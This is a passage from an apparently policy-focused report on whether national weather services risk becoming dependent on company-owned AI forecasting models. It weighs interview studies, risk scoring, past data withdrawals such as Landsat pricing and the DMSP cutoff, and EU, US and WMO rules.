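Falling costs could make public services less dependent on companies. When a global forecast required a supercomputer, a small service had to take whatever a larger one provided. Small services can now choose between several open models, and a mid-sized service can adapt one, as Canada did with a limited computing budget. NOAA's record also supports this view. It launched its AI systems and rebuilt one without Google's weights, even though it lost a fifth of its workforce in 2025. Either the cuts largely spared its AI developers or a small team was enough.

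The opposite argument is that cheap, accurate forecasts from outside will persuade governments that they no longer need their own modellers. The national service would stop training models, its specialists would leave, and after several years nobody there could tell whether a supplier's new version was worse at predicting local floods. Forecasts might improve meanwhile, so few people would notice the loss of expertise until the supplier raised its price or withdrew.

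American agencies lost staff, as this argument predicts, but AI probably did not cause the losses. In 2025, departures came to about 15 percent of the workforce across the 11 departments and agencies that GAO examined. The rate was 22.5 percent at NOAA, but it was higher at the National Institutes of Health (24 percent) and the Department of the Interior (31 percent), neither of which could have replaced its staff with an AI weather model. Presidential orders to shrink the federal workforce explain the losses much better.

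Budget totals are inconclusive because an agency that spends less on computing may have found a cheaper way to make the same forecasts, or may have stopped making them. Headcounts are also inconclusive because they count a radar technician and a model developer equally. More useful measures would be how many people at each service have retrained an operational model, and how many of them are still there a few years later.

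The two arguments also apply to different countries. A service that has never had a modelling team has no such skills to lose, and its staff may begin to learn them by running an open model. Mid-sized services that still pay for their own model and team are more at risk of losing these skills, because a finance ministry can point to free forecasts that are nearly as good or better. Once such a team has gone, the money saved on computing won't quickly replace it. The National Weather Service has been unable to quickly fill 450 posts that are much less specialised.

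## Interviews and expert judgement

Researchers have asked people in the field whether forecasters trust a company's model and what companies plan to do with data they used to sell to governments, because headcounts and budgets don't show either. The samples are small and many respondents have a commercial or institutional stake in the answer, so it helps to compare their answers with forecast scores and operating records.

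### Who Martin and Lin interviewed

Martin and Lin studied the United States, where companies play an unusually large part in weather forecasting. Martin attended two meetings of forecasters, meteorologists and users of weather data, and listed 42 people whose work had exposed them to AI. She interviewed 18 people for 30 to 60 minutes each in 2025 and 2026. Eleven worked for companies, mostly private weather firms and AI startups. Five worked or had worked for US agencies, and two were at universities. Fifteen dealt with AI in their daily work, and eight were AI practitioners.

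Only one interviewee was a Meteorologist in Charge, the head of a local National Weather Service forecast office. These interviews are therefore better evidence of how companies and researchers see AI than of how public forecasters use it. *National Weather Service (NWS) forecasters' perceptions of AI/ML* draws on interviews with 29 of the Service's forecasters, but those interviews ended in July 2023, about two years before the National Hurricane Center first used AI weather models.

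Martin first coded the interviews by what was being discussed (observations, datasets or models), who owned it and what people used it for. She also marked interviewees' hopes and worries about AI, and the changes it would demand of their organisations. The two authors then met weekly to divide these categories further, and added one for words that meteorologists and AI developers use differently. They built their argument around one of these words, "scale".

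### Pooling data or gathering users

Public forecasting grew by what Martin and Lin call "state scale". National agencies each measure their own country's weather and pool the results. Technology firms grow by "entrepreneurial scale". They attract users, collect data from them, use it to improve the product and so attract more users.

A search engine can improve as it gains users because it learns from what they click on, but more users don't give a weather app more measurements of the upper air. Even readings near the ground are hard to gather, because a company has to ask a landowner, as one meteorologist put it, "can I put a 60 foot concrete pole in your front yard?" The meteorologist had sold weather stations to road agencies, which placed them only at trouble spots rather than in an even grid, which would have been more useful for a forecasting model.

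If Martin and Lin are right, a company's lead in weather forecasting won't grow automatically as more agencies sign up. It would have to come from better models, more computing or observations nobody else has. A permanent monopoly would therefore be less likely in weather forecasting than in search, although an agency could still find it hard to replace a supplier at short notice.

### Selling data and bypassing the agencies

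The chief executive of a private weather company described the industry as a stack, with observations at the bottom, then computing, then analysis and delivery. Companies had usually worked at the top, where they didn't have to compete with NOAA's free forecasts. The executive said some companies with satellite data now believe they hold "the currency of machine learning".

Demand for weather data has risen. Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe’s Top Forecaster* (2025) describes licensees in insurance, agriculture and media paying an average of about €36,000 a year for ECMWF's data, just as ECMWF was opening its catalogue. But those customers were paying a public body for a public archive, so their spending doesn't show that private observations have found many new buyers. The people most confident that data would gain value often had data or AI forecasts to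 sell.

Ten of the 18 interviewees brought up AI models' reliance on ERA5, most of them almost as soon as AI came up. Some saw it as a weakness. The head of one startup wanted to "go up the food chain" and train on observations directly, which would let a company do without the agencies' analyses. Satellites suit this plan because they cover the globe without anyone having to own land, and some satellite companies get money from NASA and the US military. But several interviewees were wary of treating satellite readings as observations. One called them "basically models", because satellites measure the air only indirectly.

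Operating records so far provide only limited evidence that companies can use AI models to bypass public agencies, since even WeatherNext 3 starts from an ECMWF analysis. Martin and Lin write that all current AI weather models have trained on ERA5, but GraphDOP is an exception. ECMWF, a public agency, built GraphDOP, which is the kind of model that was supposed to let companies work without public agencies.

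### Forecasts that don't add up

Some interviewees doubted that AI forecasts were usable outside consumer apps. One recalled a workshop where forecasters told a GraphCast researcher that they couldn't use the model because its output lacked physical consistency. The researcher offered to optimise whatever metrics they cared about. But the forecasters wanted temperature, wind, rain and snow to make sense together, which a separate score for each variable doesn't measure. As an example of a failure, the interviewee gave a forecast of 80 degrees Fahrenheit with two feet of snow.

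Consistency matters more when another program uses the forecast. A river model uses the temperature forecast to calculate how much snow will melt and the rain forecast to calculate how much water will arrive. If the temperature and rain forecasts conflict, the model's flood forecast may be wrong even when each looks accurate on its own. The interviewee asked whether all the models that rely on weather forecasts would have to become AI models too.

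*WP-MIP* (2026), which describes a comparison of AI, hybrid and physics-based models involving 17 national services, supports part of this concern. It reports that AI models are about as skilful as leading physics-based ones but make systematic errors in high-impact weather. Specialists in checking forecasts are now developing tests for qualities they used to take for granted in physics-based forecasts. The false rain that AIFS produced in 2025 was a fault of this kind.

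Operating records contradict the broader claim that AI models serve mainly consumers, technology platforms and finance. The Hurricane Center was using Google's model the year Martin began her interviews, NOAA put AIGFS into operation that December, and Copernicus uses AIFS forecasts in its flood forecasts. Interviewees raised real objections, but agencies adopted the models faster than some interviewees expected. Canada's approach addresses the consistency problem directly, because its physics-based model still calculates the final forecast.

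### Scoring the risks in Europe

Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify such concerns in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*. Climate services turn weather and climate data into advice, such as a flood-risk assessment for a bank or planting advice for farmers. The team divided these services into an upstream part, where public bodies produce the basic data and forecasts, and a downstream part, where mostly private firms tailor them for customers.

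The four authors then made a grid of three layers (data, models and infrastructure) and six kinds of factor, from political to environmental. For each combination, they listed one risk and one opportunity upstream and the same downstream, which gave 72 items. They scored the items themselves, separately, and averaged the results. They left one item unassessed.

A risk scored 1 if it would cause minor disruption that was cheap to repair, 2 if it would limit who could use a service or how, 3 if recovery would be slow and costly, and 4 if the damage would be permanent. Opportunities scored from 1, for modestly strengthening existing services, to 4, for creating a new generation of them. The table shows the average scores, with risks as negative numbers.

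| Factor | Risks | Opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Political | −3.00 | +3.13 |
| Economic | −2.46 | +2.58 |
| Technological | −2.33 | +2.96 |
| Social | −1.97 | +2.17 |
| Legal | −1.88 | +2.42 |
| Environmental | −1.88 | +2.13 |
| All | −2.25 | +2.56 |

The main political risks were private ownership of critical infrastructure and a gradual shift towards using public data for security. Downstream economics was the only area where risks outweighed opportunities, with dependence on proprietary models scoring −3.25 and unresolved liability for AI errors scoring −3.00.

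The two scales measure different things, so the higher average for opportunities doesn't mean that AI will do more good than harm. A 3 for "measurable incremental improvement" need not be equal in size to a 3 for costly, long-term damage. Adding the two scores together, as Larosa and colleagues do to find the most favourable areas, has the same problem.

The −3.25 applies to downstream providers, not to national weather services. These providers often reach AI models through a company's paid interface and run their products on Amazon, Microsoft or Google clouds. According to Larosa and colleagues, upstream bodies such as ECMWF still control their whole production process, including the computers and quality checks.

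ECMWF's work on AIFS fits that judgement, since its own staff trained the model and retrained it when the analysis changed. ECMWF also gives users of the European Weather Cloud access to 32 Nvidia A100 chips, with ready-made software for AIFS and Anemoi. A team using all 32 chips could repeat FourCastNet's original training run in about 32 hours. But the judgement doesn't hold for every upstream body in Europe, since the Met Office's supercomputer runs in Microsoft's cloud.

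### How far the assessors agreed

Larosa and colleagues describe their agreement as "moderate". They measured it first with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assessors' alpha was 0.25, so they disagreed three-quarters as much as chance alone would produce. The team's own minimums are 0.80 for a reliable result and 0.667 for a tentative one. The team also reports an alpha of 0.90, but that includes agreement on the risks' minus signs, which the grid's design fixed in advance.

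The second measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the assessors. For a single assessor it was 0.26, which is "poor" on the team's scale, where "moderate" starts at 0.50. An average of several assessors is more reliable because some of their individual quirks cancel out:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

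With k = 4 assessors and r = 0.26, this gives 0.58. "Moderate" is therefore a fair description of the averaged scores, but not of how well the four assessors agreed. By the same formula, it would have taken about nine similar assessors to reach 0.75, the threshold for "good".

All four assessors gave the same raw score to only 6 percent of items, and their highest and lowest scores differed by two points or more on 58 percent. Pairs of assessors were within one point of each other on 72 to 90 percent of items, compared with the 62.5 percent expected if both had picked scores from 1 to 4 at random.

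If one assessor changed a score by one point, the item's average would move by 0.25, which is the whole gap between proprietary models (−3.25) and liability (−3.00). Small differences between items therefore mean little. The high rating for political risks is more reliable because it averages six items, and the assessors agreed more about risks than about opportunities.

Even if the scorers agreed, their scores could still be wrong. Three of the four authors had presented a conference paper that year, *Climate Services as Public Infrastructure*, which the new study cites as advocating public provision. A panel that included cloud companies, insurers and forecasters from small national services might have scored the same grid quite differently.

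### Who should provide climate information

Larosa and colleagues set out three positions in the debate over providing climate information. The first is that this information is a business service whose value comes from expertise, so a provider may charge for it and decide how much to share. This gives companies a reason to develop products customers want, but a town that can't pay may go without a flood-risk assessment.

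The second view treats providing weather information as a public duty. People need the information to prepare for floods and heatwaves, so restricting access is dangerous, and the state should guarantee that everyone can get it. The case is strongest for warnings and the data behind them, and weaker for a forecast tailored to one customer.

The third position leaves provision to the market but has governments help build demand. Public research bodies often create products before anyone has asked for them, and many don't suit their intended users. Governments should therefore teach people to use climate information and involve them in designing it, after which prices and competition can guide what gets produced. This would help a farmer who doesn't know what to ask for. It would do less for a firm that already knows what it wants but whose only good source of forecasts is one company's closed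 model.

Larosa and colleagues would combine the three by keeping core data and early warnings on public infrastructure and letting companies compete to tailor them. American forecasting has worked roughly this way since the Second World War. AI blurs the boundary between public and private, because global models used to be part of the public infrastructure and several companies now have their own. Insurers may blur it further. A large insurer with its own flood-risk model could insure only the safest houses and leave the rest to its competitors.

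### What services and forecasters say

ECMWF surveyed users of its forecasts in early 2026, before it launched version 2 of AIFS. *UEF Feedback session* (Hewson, 2026) presents the results. Most questions received 32 answers. The respondents included weather services and users in fields such as air traffic and renewable energy, so the results do not reflect the views of national services alone.

When asked how ECMWF should improve its forecasts of extreme temperatures, 19 respondents put better physics first, nine chose machine learning and four chose statistical correction of the output. Statistical correction's low ranking is surprising, given how much it improved ECMWF's temperature forecasts in tests, but half the respondents already adjusted ECMWF's heat forecasts themselves. A respondent in Hong Kong pointed out that correction needs dense local measurements, which makes it better suited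 to local services than to ECMWF.

The same respondent used AIFS for the tracks of tropical cyclones and ECMWF's physics-based model for their intensity, a choice consistent with the 2025 scores. A Finnish user found that AIFS often beat the physics-based model. Users most often asked for finer resolution, followed by better forecasts of extremes, gusts and heavy showers. They seem to treat AI as one more source of guidance and to know fairly well where it fails.

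Advisers from ECMWF's member states reached a similar view of the scores. According to ECMWF, they noted that machine-learning forecasts were more skilful for many variables and "less jumpy" from one run to the next. This steadiness doesn't hold for every model or storm, as Google's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were erratic.

Pack (2026) reports in *UK public trusts AI weather forecasts less than traditional methods, study finds* that around 80 percent of more than 6,000 UK adults were confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and that fewer trusted AI forecasts. In the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, Edward Pope, who led the research, called this scepticism rational because AI forecasts "aren’t routinely available to the public". However, Google now uses WeatherNext 3 in its search engine and maps, so many people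 see AI forecasts without having chosen to.

The number of national services that use company models would be a better measure of dependence. The WMO asked its members about this in 2025, along with their AI expertise and the barriers they faced. Saulo (2026), in *Invitation to participate in the WMO Consultation*, promised to give services from developing countries an overview of the answers before a meeting that June.

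European national weather services have raised their concerns jointly through their network, EUMETNET. Its *Request for Information* (2026) asks companies how EUMETNET's members could use their AI "without creating structural dependency or vendor lock-in" and how to manage the risk of rising prices. The document lists Microsoft's Copilot as an author, so EUMETNET evidently already relied to some extent on outside AI for drafting.

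EUMETNET's most urgent concern is how forecasts reach the public, rather than the models that produce them. It expects many people to ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about the weather instead of opening a weather app, and wants chatbots to preserve the wording, severity and source of official warnings. A weather service could own its model, computers and data and still need a technology company to pass on a flood warning correctly. EUMETNET cites no case of an AI weather supplier raising its prices or withdrawing a model, so its request is evidence that the services fear price rises and lock-in, but not that either has happened.

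## Past cases of withdrawal and price rises

The price rises and withdrawals that EUMETNET fears have already happened with other kinds of weather and Earth data. In three American cases, a private satellite operator, a social media company and the US military each changed the terms on which they supplied data. Public users lost something each time, but later got most of it back.

| Case | Supplier | Change | Notice | Time until reversal |
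|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat images, 1984 | NOAA, then the company EOSAT | Higher prices | Several years of planning | 8 years |
| Warnings on Twitter, 2023 | Twitter | Cap on automated posts | About a month | 5 weeks |
| Microwave images of storms, 2025 | US Defense Department | End of supply | 5 days, later 5 weeks | 5 weeks |

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often suppliers behave well. Three failures would be one per 100 years of supply if there were 30 ten-year supply arrangements, but one per 10,000 years if there were 3,000. Google's retirement of its GraphCast feed in 2026, with at least 11 weeks' notice and a replacement, drew far less attention. The cases may also make reversals look too common, since users who lose a product permanently have less to announce.

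### Landsat

The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. In the 1970s the US government sold photographic images for $8 to $50 and digital tapes for $200, and took in about $3 million a year. In 1980 NOAA, which was preparing to run the programme, predicted that raising prices five- to tenfold would eventually bring in $30 million to $40 million a year. Reaching even $30 million would have required customers to buy as many images as before after a tenfold rise, or twice as many after a fivefold rise.

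The *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* opened the Landsat programme to private operation, and NOAA chose EOSAT as the operator. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research body of Congress, EOSAT's contract let it set prices for data from the first six satellites. NOAA, a public agency, had already raised prices because the government wanted sales to pay for the programme, and EOSAT raised them again.

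Many researchers could no longer afford the images, although the satellites kept working. In 1992 Congress found that the cost had "impeded the use of such data for scientific purposes" and for other public work, according to USGS's *NLI Fees and Landsat Data Products*. This is fairly strong evidence that the cost hindered research, because Congress was criticising the results of its own policy, but it does not measure how much research was lost.

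Researchers had little bargaining power because they couldn't build a satellite and the main alternative, France's SPOT, also charged for its images. EOSAT had a contractual right to charge its prices, so only the government could change the arrangement, and it took eight years to do so. In the *Land Remote Sensing Act* (1992), Congress concluded that full commercialisation was impossible "within the foreseeable future", but kept it as a long-term goal. The federal government resumed management of the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat 9 and the Future of the Sustainable Land Imaging Program*.

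The new law did not make all images cheap immediately. EOSAT's contract did not cover Landsat 7, so Congress could require the government to sell that satellite's basic data for no more than the cost of filling an order. But Landsat 7 did not launch until April 1999, more than six years after the law passed.

The US Geological Survey made Landsat images free in 2008, and use grew enormously. Price was probably the main reason, but the growth in downloads overstates the benefit, because people download more than they need when images are free. Computers had also improved, and Williamson (1997), in *The Landsat Legacy*, had already identified powerful personal computers and mapping software as a main force behind demand for Earth images. The idea of selling Landsat data has persisted, and the Congressional Research Service predicted in *Landsat* that Congress would probably discuss privatisation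 again.

### Weather warnings on Twitter

National Weather Service offices used software to post warnings on Twitter (now X) as soon as they issued them. On 29 March 2023, Twitter announced that each account could make only 50 automated posts in 24 hours and 1,500 a month, according to the National Weather Service's *Twitter API limits to possibly affect NWS automated tweets* (2023). Fifty posts are enough for a quiet day, but during a severe weather outbreak an office could use them up on minor advisories and have none left for a tornado warning.

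Twitter offered fuller access for $42,000 a month, with the change due on 29 April, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *NWS* (2023). That is about $500,000 a year. The National Weather Service could have paid that from its budget of more than $1 billion, but a town's emergency office could not have afforded it.

The disruption began two weeks early, on 15 April, when at least five of the Service's regional accounts told followers that they could no longer post every warning automatically, as Gizmodo's *Multiple National Weather Service accounts lost API access* reported. One belonged to the office in Mount Holly, New Jersey. Hours later, storms brought hail and 40-mile-an-hour winds to part of that office's area in Pennsylvania, and the Allentown area came under a flash flood warning. According to *Here's where things stand after Twitter threatened to block severe weather alerts*, Twitter's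 developers appeared to exempt the Service late that night and invited people to nominate other public accounts for exemption.

The National Tsunami Warning Center also lost automated access that weekend and regained it on 16 April. Some reporters took this to mean that Twitter had dropped its limits for everyone. But a few days later a Weather Service official told CNN that the tsunami account had had a different problem and that the limits were still coming, according to Gray's *National Weather Service warns Twitter limits will slow delivery*. So for more than a week, forecasters did not know whether their warnings would go out automatically in the next storm.

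In late April many public accounts lost automated access to Twitter, including New York City's transit agency, which announced that it would stop posting service alerts there. The Associated Press (2023) reported that on 2 May Twitter restored free access for verified government and publicly owned services that post weather, transit and other alerts. The timing suggests that the transit agency's departure contributed to this reversal. Public alerts gave people a reason to open Twitter, and an agency that moved its alerts elsewhere might take some followers with it.

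The public lost one fast way of receiving warnings but could still get them through other channels. Gizmodo's *Twitter suspended, then unsuspended, API access for National Tsunami Warning account* reported that the tsunami centre directed followers to government apps and said that in extreme cases an alert would also go out on television and radio. FOX Weather's *Twitter changes could disrupt extreme weather alert tweets for millions* reported that NOAA had called social media a "supplemental service" when Twitter first proposed the change. The apps and broadcast alerts were already running, so no replacement had to be built. People who relied on Twitter alone were still at risk of missing warnings until they switched, and the Service could not make them switch.

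### Military satellites and hurricanes

Microwaves pass through the tops of clouds, so a microwave image can show a hurricane's eye and the ring of storms around it, even at night. Scientific American's *Hurricane Forecasters Keep Crucial Satellite Data Online after Threatened Cuts* explains that the satellites must orbit low to detect the weak microwave signals, so each one sees only a small part of the Earth at a time and often misses a given storm. In 2025 US forecasters had six of these satellites. Three belonged to the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), and a Navy centre processed their data.

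On 25 June 2025, NOAA's *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) told users that the data supply would end permanently by 30 June. Hurricane season had begun, and the news surprised officials at the National Hurricane Center. NOAA gave cybersecurity as the reason, because the Navy's processing system used an operating system too old to update. The satellites still worked, and military users would keep receiving their data.

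Hurricane specialists expected serious harm. In Local 10's *Critical hurricane forecast tool abruptly terminated* (2025), James Franklin warned of a "sunrise surprise", when the first daylight images show that a storm has become much better organised overnight. He expected errors of tens of miles in the starting positions of weaker storms, which would also make their track forecasts worse. Aircraft could not fill the gap because they were available for only about one in three Atlantic forecasts and almost none in the Pacific.

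St. John (2025), in *Government will keep sharing key satellite data for hurricane forecasts*, reports that Jeff Masters, another meteorologist, thought warnings of rapid intensification could come up to 12 hours late. A storm that barely meets the definition of rapid intensification gains 15 knots in that time, often enough to move it up a category.

NOAA disagreed, describing DMSP as one dataset among many and saying that the microwave sounders on its own satellites were the most accurate available. But those instruments produce less detailed images, according to E&E News' *Trump terminates satellite data considered crucial to storm forecasting*. Both sides may have been partly right, because a global model can use accurate but coarse soundings well, while a forecaster looking for a storm's small eye needs detail. The cut-off never took place, so nobody could check the predictions against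 a season of forecasts.

The military had launched a replacement, the first satellite of the new WSF-M series, in April 2024 and put it into operation a year later. But at the end of July 2025 the military was still working on a way to send the data to NOAA, which was receiving them by 25 September. If the data from the old satellites had stopped on 30 June, forecasters would have had neither the old data nor the new for at least a month and perhaps nearly three, in the middle of hurricane season. After that, they would have had one new satellite in place of three old ones.

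No equivalent data was for sale, and NOAA could not order the Navy to keep supplying its own, so its best hope was pressure from elsewhere in government. The Navy first postponed the cut-off to 31 July. On 28 July, Senators Hickenlooper and Murkowski (2025), of Colorado and Alaska, wrote to the Defense Secretary and NOAA's acting head to protest. The next evening, NOAA announced that the data would continue. A Navy spokesperson credited "feedback from government partners", according to Fletcher's *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025). The senators' letter probably came too late to have caused the decision by itself, but the month's delay had given many other users time to object.

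The restored supply was less reliable than forecasters would want. In *Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data Distribution Extended Beyond July 31, 2025* (2025), NOAA promised support on a "best effort (8x5) basis", meaning eight hours a day, five days a week. If the feed failed on a Friday night, users might have to wait until Monday for anyone to fix it. NSIDC, the US data centre for snow and ice, had seen gaps in the data since late spring, when the Defense Department gave the processing a lower priority. NSIDC warned that the gaps might continue.

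NOAA's *SSMI/S and WSF-M Data Outage* (2025) reports that a power fault at the Navy centre on 25 September stopped the data from both the old satellites and the new one. The new satellite had made NOAA less reliant on ageing instruments, but its data still passed through the same building as data from the old ones.

Congress later made the reversal more secure. Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper Statement on FY26 NDAA Vote* (2025) describes an amendment to the annual defence law that requires the Defense Department to keep sharing the data for as long as the satellites last. The Space Force now expects them to last until at least 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF to Operate Legacy Weather Sats Until at Least 2028*. A second WSF-M satellite is due to launch in early 2027. Three senators are still worried about gaps. Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Murkowski, King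 Make Bipartisan Push* (2026) quotes their request that the government also consider commercial satellites, which they see as a possible safeguard against an unreliable public supplier.

### How AI weather models compare

Public ownership did not prevent price rises or withdrawals. NOAA raised Landsat prices before EOSAT did, and the Defense Department gave much less notice than Twitter. In all three cases, users with only one source were the most exposed. Ownership mattered more for the remedy, because Congress could order a government department to keep sharing its data. That remedy helps American users most, since a weather service in the Caribbean has no representation in Congress. It also has little influence over Google.

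AI weather models are easier to replace than satellites. Landsat users waited years for cheaper new images. A weather service that had prepared could replace WeatherNext 3 with ECMWF's AIFS the same day and lose perhaps half a day of lead time. Google's 2025 terms for live forecasts allow it to introduce fees with a month's notice, about as long as Twitter gave in 2023. A month is very little time to rebuild and test a warning system.

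The Navy's power fault shows the risk of relying on fallbacks that share a weak point. A service that uses WeatherNext 3 could switch to AIFS if Google withdrew its model, but both models start from an ECMWF analysis, so AIFS would not protect the service against a failure at ECMWF. NOAA's AIGFS would protect it in both cases because it starts from NOAA's own analysis.

Weather services' bargaining power would also vary widely. The US National Hurricane Center gives Google evaluations and data and is a prominent user, and any withdrawal during a hurricane would be widely reported. A small service that gets the forecasts through an online form offers Google much less. If Google began to charge, such a service might move to AIFS and issue slightly worse forecasts. The charge would probably cause no public protest, unlike the sudden cut-offs of 2023 and 2025, and Google would have little reason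 to drop it. Landsat's high prices lasted eight years in similar circumstances, while the satellites kept working and users who couldn't pay went without the data.

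## Law, policy options and lessons for other critical AI

A small weather service has little bargaining power with Google, but a law could give it some. Legislators could require a company whose model feeds public warnings to meet a quality standard, to announce changes in advance, or to keep supplying forecasts for a time after it decides to end the service. The EU's detailed rules on AI and essential services largely do not impose these duties on suppliers of AI weather models.

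### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, document how the system works and show that it is accurate and robust. One high-risk category, listed in Annex III, covers critical infrastructure. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for this category now apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The law that changed the date entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

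An AI weather model would probably not count as high-risk even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions. The system must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It must be a "safety component", meaning it directly protects that infrastructure from physical harm. And a national government must have designated its user as a critical entity. Weather forecasting is not among the listed fields, and the draft also excludes systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented".

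A forecast could still come under the rules as part of someone else's system, such as one that uses predicted rain to control the pumps at a waterworks. The European Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It treats a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, but not one that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid, even though it accepts that a fault in the grid system could affect the power supply. People act on the predictions of both systems, so an operator with a flood-forecasting model could reasonably argue that it is high-risk or that it isn't.

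The company's own description of its product also matters. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Google's terms for its live forecasts require a notice that the data are not intended for real-world use. A company could keep such wording to avoid the high-risk category while weather services used its forecasts in their warnings.

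Larosa and colleagues call climate services "ambiguously categorised" under the Act. The Commission's draft guidelines settle much of that ambiguity by leaving most of these services out of the high-risk category, though the Commission wrote them before the amended definition became law and could still change them. High-risk status would do little to reduce dependence, because its duties concern how well a system works while the provider offers it. A provider that met them all could still withdraw the system or raise its price.

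### Critical entities, computer security and finance

Two EU directives deal more directly with keeping essential services running. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, governments designate important operators in eleven sectors, including energy, transport, health and public administration. These operators must assess their risks and plan for disruption, which includes identifying alternative supply chains. Larosa and colleagues treat climate services as critical infrastructure under this directive. But weather forecasting is not one of the eleven sectors, so whether a weather service has these duties depends on whether its government designates it under one of them.

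The second directive, NIS2, concerns the security of computer systems. Organisations it covers must manage risks from their direct suppliers, keep backups and report serious incidents, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. It also covers cloud companies, so Google's cloud business has security duties, but these would not stop Google from ending a working forecast feed. Both directives would mainly require a weather service to prepare for the loss of its supplier.

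Financial rules go further because they apply to the supplier directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European financial supervisors designate technology companies as critical to the financial system. Supervisors can then demand information from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A company that obstructs them faces daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Britain has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates suppliers and the financial regulators set resilience standards for them.

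Under the EU law, when a bank buys a technology service for an important function, the contract must also include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere. A German bank that uses Google's cloud for such a function therefore has a right to an orderly exit, but Germany's weather service would have no such right if it took forecasts under Google's standard terms.

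| Rules | Who has the duties | Effect on a withdrawn weather feed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Providers and users of covered systems | None |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Designated operators | Operator must plan for disruption |
| NIS2 | Covered organisations, including cloud companies | User must manage supplier risks |
| EU financial rules | Financial firms and designated suppliers | None; a bank would get a transition period |
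| UK financial rules | Designated suppliers to finance | None |

Extending the financial model to weather would give public agencies similar protection. But banks pay their suppliers, while Google doesn't charge for its forecasts, so it might stop offering its experimental feed to weather services if regulators required inspections and a compulsory transition period. The model would work better for paid contracts, or for a company that had become the main supplier to many countries.

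### US law

NOAA's agreement with Google is a cooperative research and development agreement, which US law does not treat as a purchase. The agency can contribute staff, equipment and data, but it cannot pay the company. NOAA therefore cannot withhold payment when a forecast arrives late, as a customer usually would to enforce a deadline. Any right to notice or continued supply has to come from the agreement itself.

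A paid contract would give NOAA more control. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies buying AI to guard against lock-in, for example with terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier. NOAA could use such terms if it began paying for Google's forecasts.

Congress has also considered strengthening public AI forecasting. The TAME Extreme Weather and Wildfires Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require NOAA to prepare training data for AI weather models and allow it to develop a global model. It would place no obligations on private suppliers. NOAA has since put its own AI models into operation, but a legal mandate would make it harder for a later administration to abandon the work.

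### The WMO's principles

The WMO has set out principles for working with technology companies but has been slower to turn them into rules. At a meeting for its Executive Council in June 2025, speakers from Google, Microsoft and AccuWeather said they wanted to collaborate with national weather services, not compete with them. According to the published conclusions (WMO, 2025), national services should remain the "single official and authoritative voice" for public warnings, which companies can help pass on. The conclusions also call for openness and traceability, while accepting that companies will keep some details secret to protect their investment.

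These conclusions do more to protect a weather service's authority than its supply of forecasts. A service could remain the only official source of warnings in its country even if one company produced every forecast behind them. The June meeting suggested a joint body in which governments, companies and universities would develop shared principles, but it did not propose minimum notice periods or guaranteed supply.

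A plan to let companies contribute to the WMO's Integrated Processing and Prediction System is more consequential. Through this network, designated public centres supply forecasts to other countries. In October 2025, before that month's World Meteorological Congress, Jean and colleagues wrote that the WMO was still working out how companies would contribute and expected this to take "months and years". A Joint Advisory Group on AI was to examine whether the existing rules for physics-based forecasts were enough.

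Formal membership of this network would bring a company's forecasts to services around the world, so the WMO could ask for something in return, such as documentation, advance notice of new versions and open scoring. It has no power to impose these conditions on a company that distributes its own forecasts. If a popular company refused them, the WMO's members could still sign up for the company's feed individually.

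### Keeping a public alternative

The most reliable protection against a supplier's withdrawal is a public model that is nearly as good. Larosa and colleagues recommend a publicly governed model for the whole EU, which companies and agencies could adapt instead of each building their own. AIFS already fills much of this role for global weather forecasts. The remaining task is to keep it close enough in quality to the best company model that losing the company model would do little harm.

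A rough budget shows that this is affordable. Suppose a team employs 60 specialists at $150,000 a year each and annually uses as much computing as 20 complete training runs of Huawei's Pangu-Weather, estimated earlier at $830,000 a run. The total is about $26 million a year, or $1.4 million each if ECMWF and the 17 national services in its AI project split it equally. This excludes observations and the analysis, which these bodies have to pay for anyway.

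Money alone may not keep a public model close to the best company models. Google's newest general model is perhaps half a day of lead time ahead of ECMWF's AI ensemble. Physics-based forecasts gained about one day of lead time per decade, so half a day would have taken them about five years. AI models have improved much faster, but that includes the company models ECMWF is trying to match. Finance ministries may also ask why they should pay for the second-best forecast when the best one is free. There is a good reason to pay only if they take into account what they would lose if the free one were no longer available.

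Pooling the work across countries makes it cheaper and can provide a model to countries that would otherwise have none. In a pilot project with Malawi, ECMWF and Norway's weather service train the model on large computers in Europe, and Malawi's weather service runs it on modest equipment. Participants at the WMO's June meeting also heard about a Chinese alternative, in which the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and the China Meteorological Administration offer forecasting tools on a cloud platform. This would suit a country with no modern data centre, but the forecasts would stop if the country lost access to the platform. A country in Malawi's position would still have a working model if its partners withdrew, at least until the model needed retraining.

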